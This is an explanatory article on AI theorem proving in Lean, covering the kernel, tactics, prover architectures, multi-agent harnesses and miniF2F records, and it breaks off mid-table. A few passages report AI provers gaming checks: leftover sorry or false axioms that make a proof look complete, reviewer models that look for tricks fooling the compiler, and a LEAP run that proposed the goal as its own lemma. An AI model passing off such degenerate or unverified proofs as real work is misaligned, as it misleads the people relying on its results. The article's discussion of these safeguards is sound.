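# AI-assisted theorem proving in Lean: how fast it has improved and whether forecasts have kept pace

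## What is Lean, and what does it mean for an AI to prove a theorem in it?

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical definitions, theorems and proofs as code, so that a computer can check every step. Such software is called a proof assistant. Others include Isabelle, Rocq and HOL Light, but Lean is the most popular with mathematicians and has become the usual choice for AI developers. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its Claude models had written a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. For comparison, Thomas Hales (2026) estimates in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, a statement about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years of human labor for some 500,000 lines.

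Leonardo de Moura started Lean in 2013, while at Microsoft. He had already written Z3, a program that decides automatically whether a set of logical constraints can all hold at once, and Microsoft had used it to catch thousands of software defects. But according to Lean FRO (2026), the nonprofit that has developed Lean since 2023, Z3's proofs about whole programs would break after minor edits to those programs. De Moura planned for Lean to combine Z3's kind of automation with interactive proof, in which a person guides the argument and the machine checks it. In 2017 Mario Carneiro, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, and Johannes Hölzl split off Mathlib, a separate library of mathematics written in Lean, on which most other Lean proofs build.

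### Statements as types, proofs as terms

In most programming languages, every value has a type. The number 7 is a natural number (written `7 : ℕ` in Lean), a name is a string of text, and the compiler rejects a program that adds one to the other. Lean's types can express more than those of most languages. A mathematical statement is itself a type, and the values of that type (its "terms") are the proofs of the statement. Lean FRO's *Propositions and Proofs*, a chapter of the standard textbook, explains that a user makes an assertion by writing a term `p : Prop`, where `Prop` is the type of all propositions, and proves it by writing a term `t : p`.

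Take oddness:

```lean
def IsOdd (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1
```

The symbol ∃ means "there exists", so `IsOdd 7` is the proposition that 7 = 2k + 1 for some natural number k. A proof of it is a pair consisting of a number k and a proof that 7 = 2k + 1, such as `⟨3, rfl⟩`. The term `rfl`, short for reflexivity, proves an equation whose two sides compute to the same value, as 7 and 2 × 3 + 1 do. `IsOdd 8` is also a valid type, but it has no terms.

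In Lean, a proof of an implication is a function. For example, a proof of "if n is odd, then n × n is odd" takes any proof that n is odd and returns a proof that n × n is odd. Applying a proof of "p implies q" to a proof of "p" gives a proof of "q". Logicians call this match between proofs and programs the Curry–Howard correspondence. It lets Lean check a proof by checking that a term has the right type, which compilers have done in simpler forms for decades.

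Lean's kernel is the part that checks proofs. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a book on its internals, describes it as a program with the minimum machinery needed to build expressions in Lean's logic and check them. Everything else is outside the kernel, including the editor, the automation and any AI writing the code. A mistake in those parts can waste a lot of time, but it can't make Lean accept a false theorem unless the kernel also fails to catch it. Kernels can have bugs too, so programmers have written several independent ones that can check the same proof.

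The kernel also treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so later work uses only the fact that a theorem has a proof. A clumsy machine-written proof therefore supports further theorems as well as an elegant one, which matters once proofs run to millions of lines that no person will read.

### A proof in five moves

Lean users mostly write tactics, which are commands that help Lean construct the proof term. Hardly anyone writes the term for a large proof directly. Lean FRO's *Tactics* compares tactics to the instructions in an informal proof, such as "apply the previous lemma, and simplify".

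A set of slides by de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, introduces tactics with the theorem that the square of an odd number is odd, and *Classic Proofs*, a chapter of an online tutorial, uses the same example. On paper the proof takes one line: if n = 2k + 1, then n² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1. With Mathlib's tactics loaded, one way to write it in Lean is:

```lean
theorem odd_square (n : ℕ) : IsOdd n → IsOdd (n * n) := by
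  intro h
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h
  use 2 * k * k + 2 * k
  rw [hk]
  ring
```

The first line names the theorem and gives its formal statement, which runs up to the `:=`. The word `by` opens a list of tactics. At that point the editor displays what the author has to work with and, after the symbol ⊢, the goal:

```
n : ℕ
⊢ IsOdd n → IsOdd (n * n)
```

The goal is an implication, so the proof may assume its left-hand side. The tactic `intro h` does this and gives the assumption the name `h`:

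```
n : ℕ
h : IsOdd n
⊢ IsOdd (n * n)
```

By definition `h` is a pair, a number and a proof about that number. The `obtain` line takes the pair apart:

```
n k : ℕ
hk : n = 2 * k + 1
⊢ IsOdd (n * n)
```

Now the goal calls for a pair of the same kind, so the author has to name a number. `use 2 * k * k + 2 * k` names it, and what remains is to show that it works:

```
⊢ n * n = 2 * (2 * k * k + 2 * k) + 1
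```

(The lines above the goal stay the same from here on.) Next, `rw [hk]` rewrites n as 2k + 1 wherever it occurs:

```
⊢ (2 * k + 1) * (2 * k + 1) = 2 * (2 * k * k + 2 * k) + 1
```

Finally `ring`, a tactic for algebraic identities, multiplies out both sides, gets 4k² + 4k + 1 for each, and closes the last goal. Lean has assembled a proof term from the five steps, and the kernel checks that term. `ring` is a substantial program, but nobody has to trust it, because the kernel would reject any faulty term it produced.

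Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and one of Lean's best-known advocates, told de Moura, "You have written my favorite computer game." The comparison is fair, since the display is like a board and the tactics are like moves. Most moves are routine. In this proof, only the `use` line took any thought, because it contains the one thing the author had to find. Long proofs have many such lines, which are hard for both people and machines to get right.

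### Errors, sorry and axioms

If the author had picked the wrong number, say `2 * k * k + k`, the first four tactics would still run, but `ring` would find 4k on one side of the equation and 2k on the other, and Lean would report an error. De Moura's slides contain a shorter failure, an attempt to prove that 3 is odd with k = 2, which would require 3 to equal 5. If the author instead left out the last line, Lean would report an error and print the unsolved goals. For a proof this small, the feedback arrives within seconds as text, so a language model can read it and try again. Developers can also use whether the kernel accepts a proof as a reward when they train models by reinforcement learning.

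Lean has a placeholder for missing proofs, `sorry`, which closes any goal. With `sorry` in place of `ring`, the file still compiles, but Lean warns that the declaration uses `sorry`. Authors constantly use it to lay out a long proof as a chain of intermediate claims, putting `sorry` under each and filling in the proofs later. A leftover `sorry` can also go unnoticed, because the editor shows its marks of approval beside a theorem even when a lemma that the theorem cites still depends on one, according to Lean FRO's *Validating a Lean Proof*.

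The command `#print axioms` exposes this. It lists everything that a theorem assumes without proof, directly or through other theorems, and an unfinished proof anywhere in the chain shows up there as `sorryAx`. That axiom supplies a term of any type at all, so, as Lean FRO's *Axioms* warns, it can prove anything. A finished proof should list at most the three axioms on which standard Lean mathematics rests, which Lean FRO's *Axioms and Computation* explains at length:

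- `propext` makes two propositions equal when each implies the other, so that one can replace the other anywhere.
- `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat related objects as the same object. Relate two whole numbers when they leave the same remainder on division by 7, and in the resulting system 4 and 11 become one element.
- `Classical.choice` produces an element of any type that is not empty, without a recipe for finding it. Together with the other two it implies that every proposition is either true or false.

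A mathematician trained on set theory gives up nothing by accepting these axioms. Bresolin and Mamino's *Reflections on Trusting Lean* cites earlier results that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when standard set theory with infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals" is consistent. These cardinals are infinite sets so large that the standard axioms can't prove they exist. But anyone can declare further axioms in Lean, including false ones, and a single false axiom is enough to derive 1 = 0.

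So a claim that an AI has proved a theorem in Lean should mean at least that somebody fixed a formal statement, the AI wrote code, the kernel accepted the resulting term as a proof of exactly that statement, and the proof uses no axioms beyond the standard three. The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what it should.

### Stating, formalizing, discovering

Even a claim that meets this standard can describe very different amounts of work, because news reports tend to run three tasks together.

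One task is to write a formal statement, which means translating a sentence of mathematics into a Lean type and needs no proof. The tutorial Learn X in Y Minutes states the Collatz conjecture in a single line after two short definitions, with `sorry` where the proof would go. The conjecture is that you always reach 1 if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. Google DeepMind maintains a repository of conjectures in this form. Translation involves choices even in easy cases. The theorem above is about natural numbers, while the version in *Classic Proofs* is about integers and so also covers −3. Both are reasonable readings of "the square of an odd number is odd".

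A second task is formalization, which starts from a proof that mathematicians already have and supplies every detail that the kernel needs. It is usually called autoformalization when an AI does it. The Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is an example, since Andrew Wiles had completed a proof in the 1990s. Anthropic's agents proved 30,300 intermediate theorems and used 29,500 of them in the final argument. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to formalize the same theorem, said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. He is surely right about the theorem, which hardly anyone doubted, but the proof is much more useful as evidence of what AI systems can do.

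Formalization sometimes settles a real doubt. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist, asked the Lean community to check a theorem of his that he still had "some small lingering doubts" about. Johan Commelin led a team that verified it with only minor corrections. Lean FRO says the team did this without fully understanding the proof.

The remaining task is proof discovery, finding a proof that nobody had. This does not require Lean. Mathematicians have always worked out proofs in prose and left the checking to colleagues, and a language model that has learned from mathematical prose can write an argument in the same way. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up when an outside force acts on the fluid. Hales notes that an autoformalization accompanied the announcement, so the argument and its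 Lean version were separate products. Other systems look for the proof in Lean from the start, such as AlphaProof, with which Google DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

A system can find a proof in prose and still struggle to write it in Lean, because a prose proof leaves many small steps to the reader. Euclid's argument that there are infinitely many primes, for example, takes a prime p that divides n! + 1 and supposes that p is no larger than n. Then p also divides n!, so it divides 1, which is absurd. The Lean version in *Classic Proofs* has to establish that p is positive before it can conclude that p divides n!. It then has to apply a Mathlib lemma named `Nat.dvd_add_right`, in the correct direction, to conclude that p divides 1. Finally, it needs the facts that a divisor of 1 is at most 1 and that a prime is at least 2, and a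 tactic to derive the contradiction. These steps are easy for a mathematician, but in Lean a misremembered name or a missing hypothesis at any of them stops the proof from compiling.

Models also had far less Lean than prose to learn from, and some of that Lean was out of date. The community finished moving Mathlib from Lean 3 to Lean 4 in July 2023, according to Lean FRO's *About*, and Lean 3 code does not run in Lean 4. Stronger tactics make proofs easier to write by handling more of the small steps. *Classic Proofs* gives a second proof of Euclid's theorem in which a newer tactic, `grind`, does most of them.

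Mitchell Taylor (2026) writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* that in February 2026 autoformalizing a research paper was still far from trivial and produced extremely poor code. Within a month, Taylor and a collaborator had formalized two of their joint papers in Lean, and by November more than a dozen colleagues had done the same with theirs. This is one mathematician's account of one research community, but it carries some weight because Taylor had little programming experience and had learned Lean in about ten hours of classes.

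### Mathlib and the missing definitions

Mathlib reached 2 million lines of code on October 28, 2025, according to *2 million*, a thread on the community's chat server (van Doorn, 2025). Buzzard replied there that he had heard over 300,000 of the lines were blank. De Moura put the total at more than 2.2 million lines in May 2026, and Hales put it at 2.5 million in October 2026, with nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. More than 700 people built the library over nine years. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is about five times as long, but comparing them by length makes the proof look more impressive than it should, because Mathlib's contributors curate their code for reuse.

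Definitions matter as much as theorems in determining what an AI can prove. Stating the Collatz conjecture requires only arithmetic. *Classic Proofs* also states the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the points where certain functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, equal zero. That statement is only a few lines long too, but only because Mathlib already contains L-functions, the characters that define them, and the underlying complex analysis. Otherwise, somebody would have had to build all of these before anyone could state the hypothesis, let alone attempt a proof.

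For most of Lean's history, this limited what AI systems could try. A prover cannot search for a proof of something that nobody has stated in Lean, so developers worked mainly with mathematics that Mathlib covered. Olympiad problems suited them well because they need little beyond school mathematics, but even here Mathlib had gaps. It had no definition of "odd", for example, and used "not even" instead. Contributors added the definition around 2020, in a change titled *feat(data/nat/parity,data/int/parity): odd numbers*, so that people could state olympiad problems literally.

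Research mathematics was much further out of reach. According to Lean FRO, the human-led Fermat project has had to create formal definitions of advanced number-theoretic objects. Taylor estimates that Mathlib now covers most of an undergraduate degree and a good part of graduate school, and de Moura reckons that it needs fewer than 1,000 more definitions to cover modern research fully.

AI systems can increasingly write such definitions themselves. Taylor distinguishes autoformalization, where the model writes the Lean code with little human input, from "semi-autoformalization", where a person guides the definitions and statements and the model does the rest. A person is useful in that role because the kernel will accept a well-formed definition of the wrong object.

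## How do language models find proofs that Lean accepts?

A Lean tactic is a short piece of text, so a language model trained on enough Lean code can suggest one for any goal. Many suggestions are wrong, but Lean rejects those quickly and with little compute. All the main methods since 2020 depend on this. They differ in how much the model writes before Lean checks it and in what the system does after a rejection.

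### One tactic at a time

OpenAI's GPT-f searched for proofs step by step. Polu and Sutskever built it for Metamath, a proof assistant with much smaller steps than Lean's, and described it in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (2020). Older automated provers were bad at coming up with expressions like the one after `use` in the proof about odd squares, and Polu and Sutskever wanted a system that could do this. A follow-up project called PACT brought GPT-f to Lean in 2021.

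They trained a model with 774 million parameters on pairs consisting of a goal and the step that the library's proof took there. To prove a new theorem, GPT-f ran the following loop:

1. Put the theorem in a queue of open goals.
2. Take the goal with the best score from the queue.
3. Sample 32 tactics for it from the model and drop the duplicates.
4. Apply each tactic and discard those that the proof checker rejects.
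5. Add the subgoals that the surviving tactics produce to the queue. A tactic that leaves no subgoals closes its goal.
6. Stop when the closed goals add up to a proof of the theorem, or after 128 passes through the loop.

The score of a goal is the sum of the log-probabilities that the model gave to the tactics leading to it:

```
score(goal) = log p(tactic 1) + log p(tactic 2) + ... + log p(tactic m)
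```

Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so each step lowers the score, and the search tends to try many short partial proofs before it extends any of them far.

The search needs several branches because Lean can accept a tactic that leads nowhere. In the proof about odd squares, for example, a wrong number causes no error until `ring` fails two tactics later, and the search then needs another branch to return to. Searching this way takes a lot of computation. GPT-f ran four searches per theorem, and a test on about 1,000 theorems took about 1,000 GPU-hours.

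### Training on the proofs that Lean accepts

A successful search produces a proof that the model can train on. *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2022) applied expert iteration, which alternates between searching and training, to Lean. In each round, the current model attempts every statement in a large set, and nobody has to supply proofs of these statements. The system keeps the proofs that Lean accepts, adds them to the human-written proofs from Mathlib and to its own from earlier rounds, and retrains the original model on the whole collection. The next round uses the retrained model.

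The model also learned to predict how long a proof each goal still needed, choosing among eleven categories, including one for "infinite". Goals that a search had visited but never proved went into that category, so the model learned which goals to avoid.

Over eight rounds, the share of held-out Mathlib theorems that the model proved in one attempt rose from 56.3% to 62.6%. Polu and colleagues estimate that using the same compute only for search would have achieved much less.

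The supply of statements limited the method. Unlike a program that learns Go by playing against itself, a prover has no opponent whose strength always matches its own. If every statement in its set is too hard, it finds no proofs and learns nothing. Polu and colleagues therefore collected statements of varied difficulty, partly by hand.

### AlphaProof

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind used a version of Gemini to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, each in many different ways, producing 80 million formal statements. On 50 representative olympiad problems, the translator was right 60% of the time. Its mistakes mattered little because the prover could still try to prove or disprove a mistranslated problem.

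AlphaProof combines a 3-billion-parameter network with a tree search. The network takes the current goal as input and outputs candidate tactics and an estimate of how far away the proof is. DeepMind trained the network first on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then on 300,000 goal–tactic pairs from Mathlib, and then by reinforcement learning.

The network receives a reward of −1 for every tactic, so shorter proofs score higher. No person or second model grades the reasoning. An attempt ends when Lean verifies a complete proof or the search budget runs out. When a tactic splits a goal into several parts, the total counts only the longest branch, which encourages the network to split goals into parts of similar difficulty.

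The search distinguishes two situations. An ordinary goal needs only one tactic that works (an OR node), while a goal that has split needs a proof of every part (an AND node). At an ordinary goal *s*, the search follows the tactic *a* that maximizes

```
Q(s,a) + c(s) · π(a|s)^(1/τ) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (N(s,a) + 1),    where Q(s,a) = γ^(−V(s,a) − 1)
```

Here *V* is minus the estimated number of tactics still needed, and *γ* is a discount factor. With one tactic to go, *V* is −1 and *Q* is 1, and *Q* shrinks as the remaining proof gets longer. The other term favors tactics that have a high probability *π* under the network but that the search has tried only a few times. *N* counts the tries, *τ* adjusts how strongly *π* counts, and *c* sets the weight of exploration. At an AND node the search uses 1 − *Q* instead, so it goes to the hardest unproved part first. This order makes sense because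 proving the easy parts is wasted effort if the hardest one can't be proved.

During training, a program called the matchmaker gave each worker a statement, an instruction to prove or disprove it, and a search budget. It more often chose statements that AlphaProof had recently solved in some attempts but not in others, and it raised the budget after failures. AlphaProof then trained on the successful proofs and disproofs. This took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip), and translating the problems took about 100,000 more. The training also reduced the amount of searching needed later. With a small search of 300 steps per problem, the final network solved about 30% of past olympiad problems, a level that earlier versions could not reach even with far more searching.

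AlphaProof went through another round of training for each of the hardest problems. Gemini wrote variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalizations and possible lemmas, then used the most promising ones to write more, until there were hundreds of thousands. A copy of the network ran the same reinforcement learning loop on the original problem and its variants. This gave the prover a supply of easier statements related to the hard one, which expert iteration had lacked.

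In tests by Hubert and colleagues on olympiad and Putnam problems (the Putnam is a North American competition for undergraduates), raising AlphaProof's search from 2 TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours per problem increased the share solved by more than 10 percentage points. Problem-specific training added about 15 more points but used up to 500 TPU-days per problem. At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof needed two to three days of this training for each of the three problems it solved. Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that few university groups could afford this much computation.

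### Whole proofs and repair

Another line of work dropped the search tree and had the model write the entire proof before compiling it. Hubert and colleagues credit Baldur, a system from 2023, with doing this first. With this approach, the model can plan the whole argument, and developers don't need to build a custom search engine. But one wrong lemma name in a forty-line proof can make the whole attempt fail.

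The simplest response to a failed proof is to try again. If a model proves a theorem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, then at least one of *k* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For twenty attempts, this probability is 64% if *p* is 5%, but only 0.2% if *p* is 0.01%. So resampling helps mostly on problems that the model can nearly solve. *Prover Agent* (Baba, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that resampling stopped helping after about 80 attempts.

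The system can also repair a failed proof by showing it to the model with Lean's error messages and asking for a corrected version. Repair improved results when the system started from 50 or 100 first drafts. When it started from one or ten, repair did worse than plain resampling, even after 100 rounds, because each repair stays close to the draft it starts from, and fixing a draft's errors rarely turns a bad plan into a good one.

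Models also differ a lot in how well they use error messages. In *LEAP*, Kung, Song and colleagues (2026) gave two models 30 olympiad-style problems. Google's general-purpose Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 6 in 128 separate attempts, but 11 with a single attempt and up to 20 revisions. Goedel-Prover-V2, a model trained specifically to write Lean, solved 3 with separate attempts and 2 with revisions. A difference of one problem is noise, but Goedel-Prover-V2 didn't improve with revisions as Gemini did.

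Developers still train specialized models that write whole proofs. *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes one trained with reinforcement learning, in which an attempt earns a reward only if it compiles and proves the intended statement. The system makes eight attempts at each problem and trains only on problems with one to five successes, because the training method compares good attempts with bad ones. The researchers found that reinforcement learning added only modestly to what the model had already learned from worked proofs, which they attribute to the quality of those proofs.

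### Splitting a theorem into lemmas

Repair struggles when a proof is too long for the model to get nearly right in one go. Mathematicians handle long proofs by stating lemmas, and Lean's `sorry` lets a model do the same. For the theorem about odd squares, a sketch could look like this:

```lean
lemma square_form (k : ℕ) :
    (2 * k + 1) * (2 * k + 1) = 2 * (2 * k * k + 2 * k) + 1 := by
  sorry

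theorem odd_square (n : ℕ) : IsOdd n → IsOdd (n * n) := by
  intro h
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h
  use 2 * k * k + 2 * k
  rw [hk]
  exact square_form k
```

Lean confirms that the theorem follows from the lemma, and the system can then work on the lemma by itself.

*A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes how the main systems of 2025 split theorems into subgoals. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 split hard theorems to make training data, turning the successful subproofs into worked examples of reasoning for reinforcement learning. Hilbert splits theorems while it is proving them. A general-purpose model reasons in prose, and a specialized model writes the Lean. When a direct attempt fails, Hilbert writes a sketch and treats each subgoal as a new theorem, which it may split again. ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 combines lemmas with repair, library search and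 a separate geometry engine.

LEAP does the whole job with a general-purpose model:

1. Take an open goal, write a proof in prose, translate it into Lean, and repair it from the error messages.
2. If that fails, write a plan in prose and translate it into a Lean sketch in which only the new lemmas contain `sorry`.
3. Have Lean check that the goal follows from the lemmas, and have a reviewer (another call to the language model) judge whether the lemmas are relevant and easier than the goal.
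4. Add the lemmas to a shared graph of goals, unless this would make the argument circular.
5. Repeat for each new lemma, and return to step 2 with a different plan if a lemma goes nowhere.

Step 3 includes a reviewer because a sketch can be logically valid but useless. Kung and colleagues ran LEAP without the reviewer on one of the hardest problems from the 2025 Putnam competition. The system unfolded the definitions in a statement, folded them back up, and proposed the original statement as a lemma for proving itself. Lean accepted this because every statement follows from itself. LEAP needed two runs to solve the problem with the reviewer and failed in all eight runs without it.

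The shared graph also helps, because different parts of a proof often need the same lemma. When branches could not share lemmas, LEAP solved 22 of the 30 easier olympiad-style problems and 12 of the 30 harder ones. With the graph, it solved 25 and 17.

### General-purpose models in a harness

LEAP is an example of a harness, the software around a model that supplies tools, memory and a division of labor. A few years ago, general-purpose models wrote Lean so badly that developers usually had to train their own. Now that these models write it better, Requena and colleagues wanted to find out how simple a harness can be. In their agent, AxProverBase, the model proposes a proof and the compiler checks it. If the proof fails, the compiler returns the errors, or the open goal at each `sorry`. If it passes, a reviewer model checks that the theorem hasn't been altered and looks for tricks that fool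 the compiler. The loop runs up to 50 times, and the model can search Mathlib and the web before each proposal.

They added the parts one at a time, using Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 Putnam problems. Feedback from failed attempts helped most by far, followed by memory and then search tools. In the best version of memory, the model kept short notes for itself. It proved about 7% more theorems this way, at 20% lower cost, than when it was shown its last five attempts in full. A complete record would have been worse still, because it would fill up the text that the model can take in at once. The finished agent nearly matched Hilbert on Putnam problems while using 4.2 million tokens per problem, compared with Hilbert's 1,880 million, and its model had no special training for theorem proving.

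AI can also design harnesses. In *AIPROVER*, Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent repeatedly rewrite the harness around Leanstral 1.5, an open-weight model. It kept a record of every rejected design so that it would not repeat one. They tested the system on 771 theorems, most from research papers, and it had to write both the statement and the proof. The evolved harness raised the share of outputs that compiled from 57.6% to 84.4%, but the share that also fully proved the right theorem rose only from 15.7% to 22.6%. Alternating further harness changes with model training raised that share to 36.7%.

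In that training, a finished proof of the wrong theorem earns partial credit of 0.30, and an unfinished proof of the right one earns 0.50. With an all-or-nothing reward, the model would learn nothing from a batch in which every attempt fails, as happens in most batches on hard problems.

### Keeping track of a large project

These methods are not enough for a project with thousands of lemmas. When Anthropic first set a team of Claude agents to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, the agents made some early progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. An agent can only work with a limited amount of text at once, and it keeps track of earlier work less reliably as a long job goes on. The lemmas, definitions and half-finished attempts in a project of this size far exceed that limit, so each agent works from partial, outdated information. The effort succeeded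 after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform from a group at Columbia University and their collaborators.

*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems with the obvious way to divide a proof among agents, which is to lay it all out in shared files with a `sorry` under each lemma for them to fill in. Lean has to recompile every file that depends on a changed lemma, even if only the lemma's proof changed. Agents who edit the same files also interfere with each other. Some earlier projects had all changes pass through one queue for approval, but the queue became the bottleneck.

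Prove2Me keeps statements and proofs in separate files. A statement file contains the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof, and nobody can edit it after submission. A proof file contains a theorem called `solution`, which must have exactly the same type as the statement and use neither `sorry` nor any new axiom. Because later proofs rely only on a lemma's statement, an agent can import and build on a lemma that nobody has proved yet.

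Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a theorem about cubes in *n* dimensions. If you pick more than half of the corners, at least one of them has √*n* or more neighbors among the corners you picked. One proof file imports four lemmas, mostly about matrix eigenvalues, and derives the theorem from them. Each lemma is a separate task, which an agent can work on without downloading or compiling the main theorem. Once all four lemmas are proved, the platform marks the theorem as proved.

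The statements and the links between them form a directed acyclic graph. "Directed" means that each link runs from a theorem to a lemma it uses, and "acyclic" means that no chain of links forms a loop, which would make the argument circular. Agents can't remember the project's history, but they can use the graph to look up which statements are still open and which results depend on them, and then choose their next task.

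An agent also needs to check whether somebody has already proved a statement before trying to prove it. Lean code is hard to search by meaning, so Prove2Me requires a plain-language description of every statement and searches those descriptions. Agents are instructed to search before adding anything new, and the platform gives credit for statements that other proofs import. The project leader fixes the main statements in advance so that agents don't state the same lemma in incompatible ways.

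False statements still get in, and agents can remove them by proving their negations. In the project on cubes, one agent built on a lemma that left out a boundary case, and another agent then disproved it. The first agent submitted a corrected version, which completed that part of the proof.

Between June and July 2026, six agents on two consumer subscriptions used the Prove2Me platform to formalize a textbook in 151,000 lines for about $400. An earlier swarm of 30,000 agents had formalized a textbook in 130,000 lines for about $100,000. The platform does not account for the whole difference, because the models had improved, the books were different, and flat-rate subscriptions are not comparable with metered prices, as Chen and colleagues themselves point out.

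### How much comes from the model?

Jana and colleagues tested enough combinations of model and harness on their 771 theorems to show the effect of changing one while holding the other fixed. The figures below show the percentage of theorems that each combination stated correctly and fully proved in at least one of four attempts. The coding agent is Claude Code for the Claude models and Codex for the GPT models. OpenGauss and Numina-Lean-Agent are Lean harnesses that run on top of the coding agent.

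| Model | One pass, no tools | Coding agent | With OpenGauss | With Numina-Lean-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11.3 | 14.8 | 27.4 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.0 | 41.9 | 54.3 | 72.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.0 | 22.8 | 20.4 | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25.2 | 34.1 | 41.9 | 44.5 |

Within Claude Code, replacing Opus 4.7 with Opus 5 added 27 points. With Opus 5, adding Numina-Lean-Agent to Claude Code raised the score by 31. On these numbers, the model and the harness matter about equally, but the GPT results show that their effects aren't independent. The two GPT models nearly tied when they had to write everything in one pass. In a harness, the older one got slightly worse and the newer one improved by as much as 19 points. A harness gives a model the chance to notice and fix its mistakes, and a one-pass test doesn't measure whether it can.

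(Language models judged whether each statement was correct, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The gaps are large enough to survive a fair amount of judging error.)

Requena and colleagues saw the same pattern on Putnam problems. On their own, the Claude and Gemini models they tested each solved about 5% within 20 attempts, but in the same harness, the Claude models proved about three times as many theorems as the Gemini models. Part of this gap came from bad imports, often of files from outdated versions of Lean and Mathlib. These caused 56% of Gemini 3 Flash's errors and 33% of Gemini 3 Pro's, but about 1% or less of the Claude models' errors.

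A harness can also work better with one model than with another. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 13 of Kung and colleagues' 30 easier problems in Numina-Lean-Agent and 25 in LEAP. Numina-Lean-Agent solved 23 in its usual setup, which runs on Claude Opus 4.5 and uses Gemini only as a discussion partner.

The choice of model now makes little difference to whether a simple lemma gets proved. In *Numina Fuse*, Asher, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran seven models in the same harness on 52 lemmas, and each proved between 45 and 52. The cost per proved lemma ranged from 4 to 53 cents. Their system therefore uses an expensive model to plan the work and cheaper ones to prove the lemmas.

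Asher and colleagues also report that much of their harness became unnecessary during 2026. Their tool began as a single agent with Lean tools and then became a fixed sequence of writing, reviewing and proving agents. Later the team added rules that prompted any agent that stopped early. As models became able to work longer without help, the team removed these parts. For the last two weeks of their largest project, one researcher stopped using the tool and instead directed Claude agents, which wrote up to 25,000 new lines a day. A single session in the tool produced about 10,000, but the comparison favors the newer arrangement because it ran several agents in parallel. The team did not measure the effects of most of its design changes. They expect the useful part of a harness to be the record of the project's state, and they favor a graph of Lean statements like the one in Prove2Me.

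### What the shift to general models implies

Until about 2025, building a better Lean prover usually required a team to collect Lean data and train a specialized model. That model could fall behind within months because Lean and Mathlib change often. Now, when a company improves its general-purpose model, it also gets a better prover. A general-purpose model, which Anthropic describes as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, formalized Fermat's Last Theorem. Progress in Lean therefore depends less on how many people work on theorem proving and more on the much larger sums that companies spend on AI in general. Improvements also reach outsiders sooner, since anyone with a subscription and a free harness can use the model.

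Specialized training is still useful when cost matters. Leang and colleagues' smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, outscores the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on a set of school competition problems. General models can also use specialized provers. Jana and colleagues gave Claude Code their trained prover, with Claude Opus 5 planning the proofs and the smaller model writing the Lean. This raised Claude Code's score on the 771 theorems from 41.9% to 79.8%. The combination scored higher than Opus 5 with Numina-Lean-Agent and cost less, at $1.55 per attempt instead of $2.03.

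## How fast have benchmark scores risen, and what do the scores measure?

Most of the problem sets behind the scores in the previous section are too new to show how provers improved over several years, but two older benchmarks can. miniF2F contains school and contest problems written in Lean and other proof assistants, with 244 for development and 244 for testing. PutnamBench contains problems from the Putnam competition, where the median score is usually zero out of 120. On both, a system receives a formal statement and has to write a proof that the proof assistant accepts.

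One easy Putnam problem, from 1988, is to prove that if *a* and *b* are whole numbers greater than 1, then *ab* = *xy* + *xz* + *yz* + 1 for some positive whole numbers *x*, *y* and *z*. *PutnamBench* (Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues, 2024) includes a Lean proof of it by GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The proof sets *x* = *a* − 1, *y* = *b* − 1 and *z* = 1 in a `use` line, then uses standard tactics for the algebra. Harder Putnam problems need several such ideas and a long argument to connect them.

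### From launch to saturation

*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) collects miniF2F scores from the papers on each system. The table below lists some of the records among them, all for the 244 test problems in Lean. A dash in this table or the next means the source gives no budget in comparable units.

| Date | System | miniF2F problems solved | Attempts per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
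| September 2021 | PACT | 29.2% | 8 |
| May 2022 | HyperTree Proof Search | 41.0% | 64 |
| July 2024 | InternLM2-StepProver | 54.5% | 64 |
| August 2024 | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | 63.5% | 32 searches of 6,400 generations |
| April 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 88.9% | 8,192 |
| July 10, 2025 | Kimina-Prover | 92.2% | up to about 42,000 |
| July 31, 2025 | Seed-Prover | 99.6% | – |

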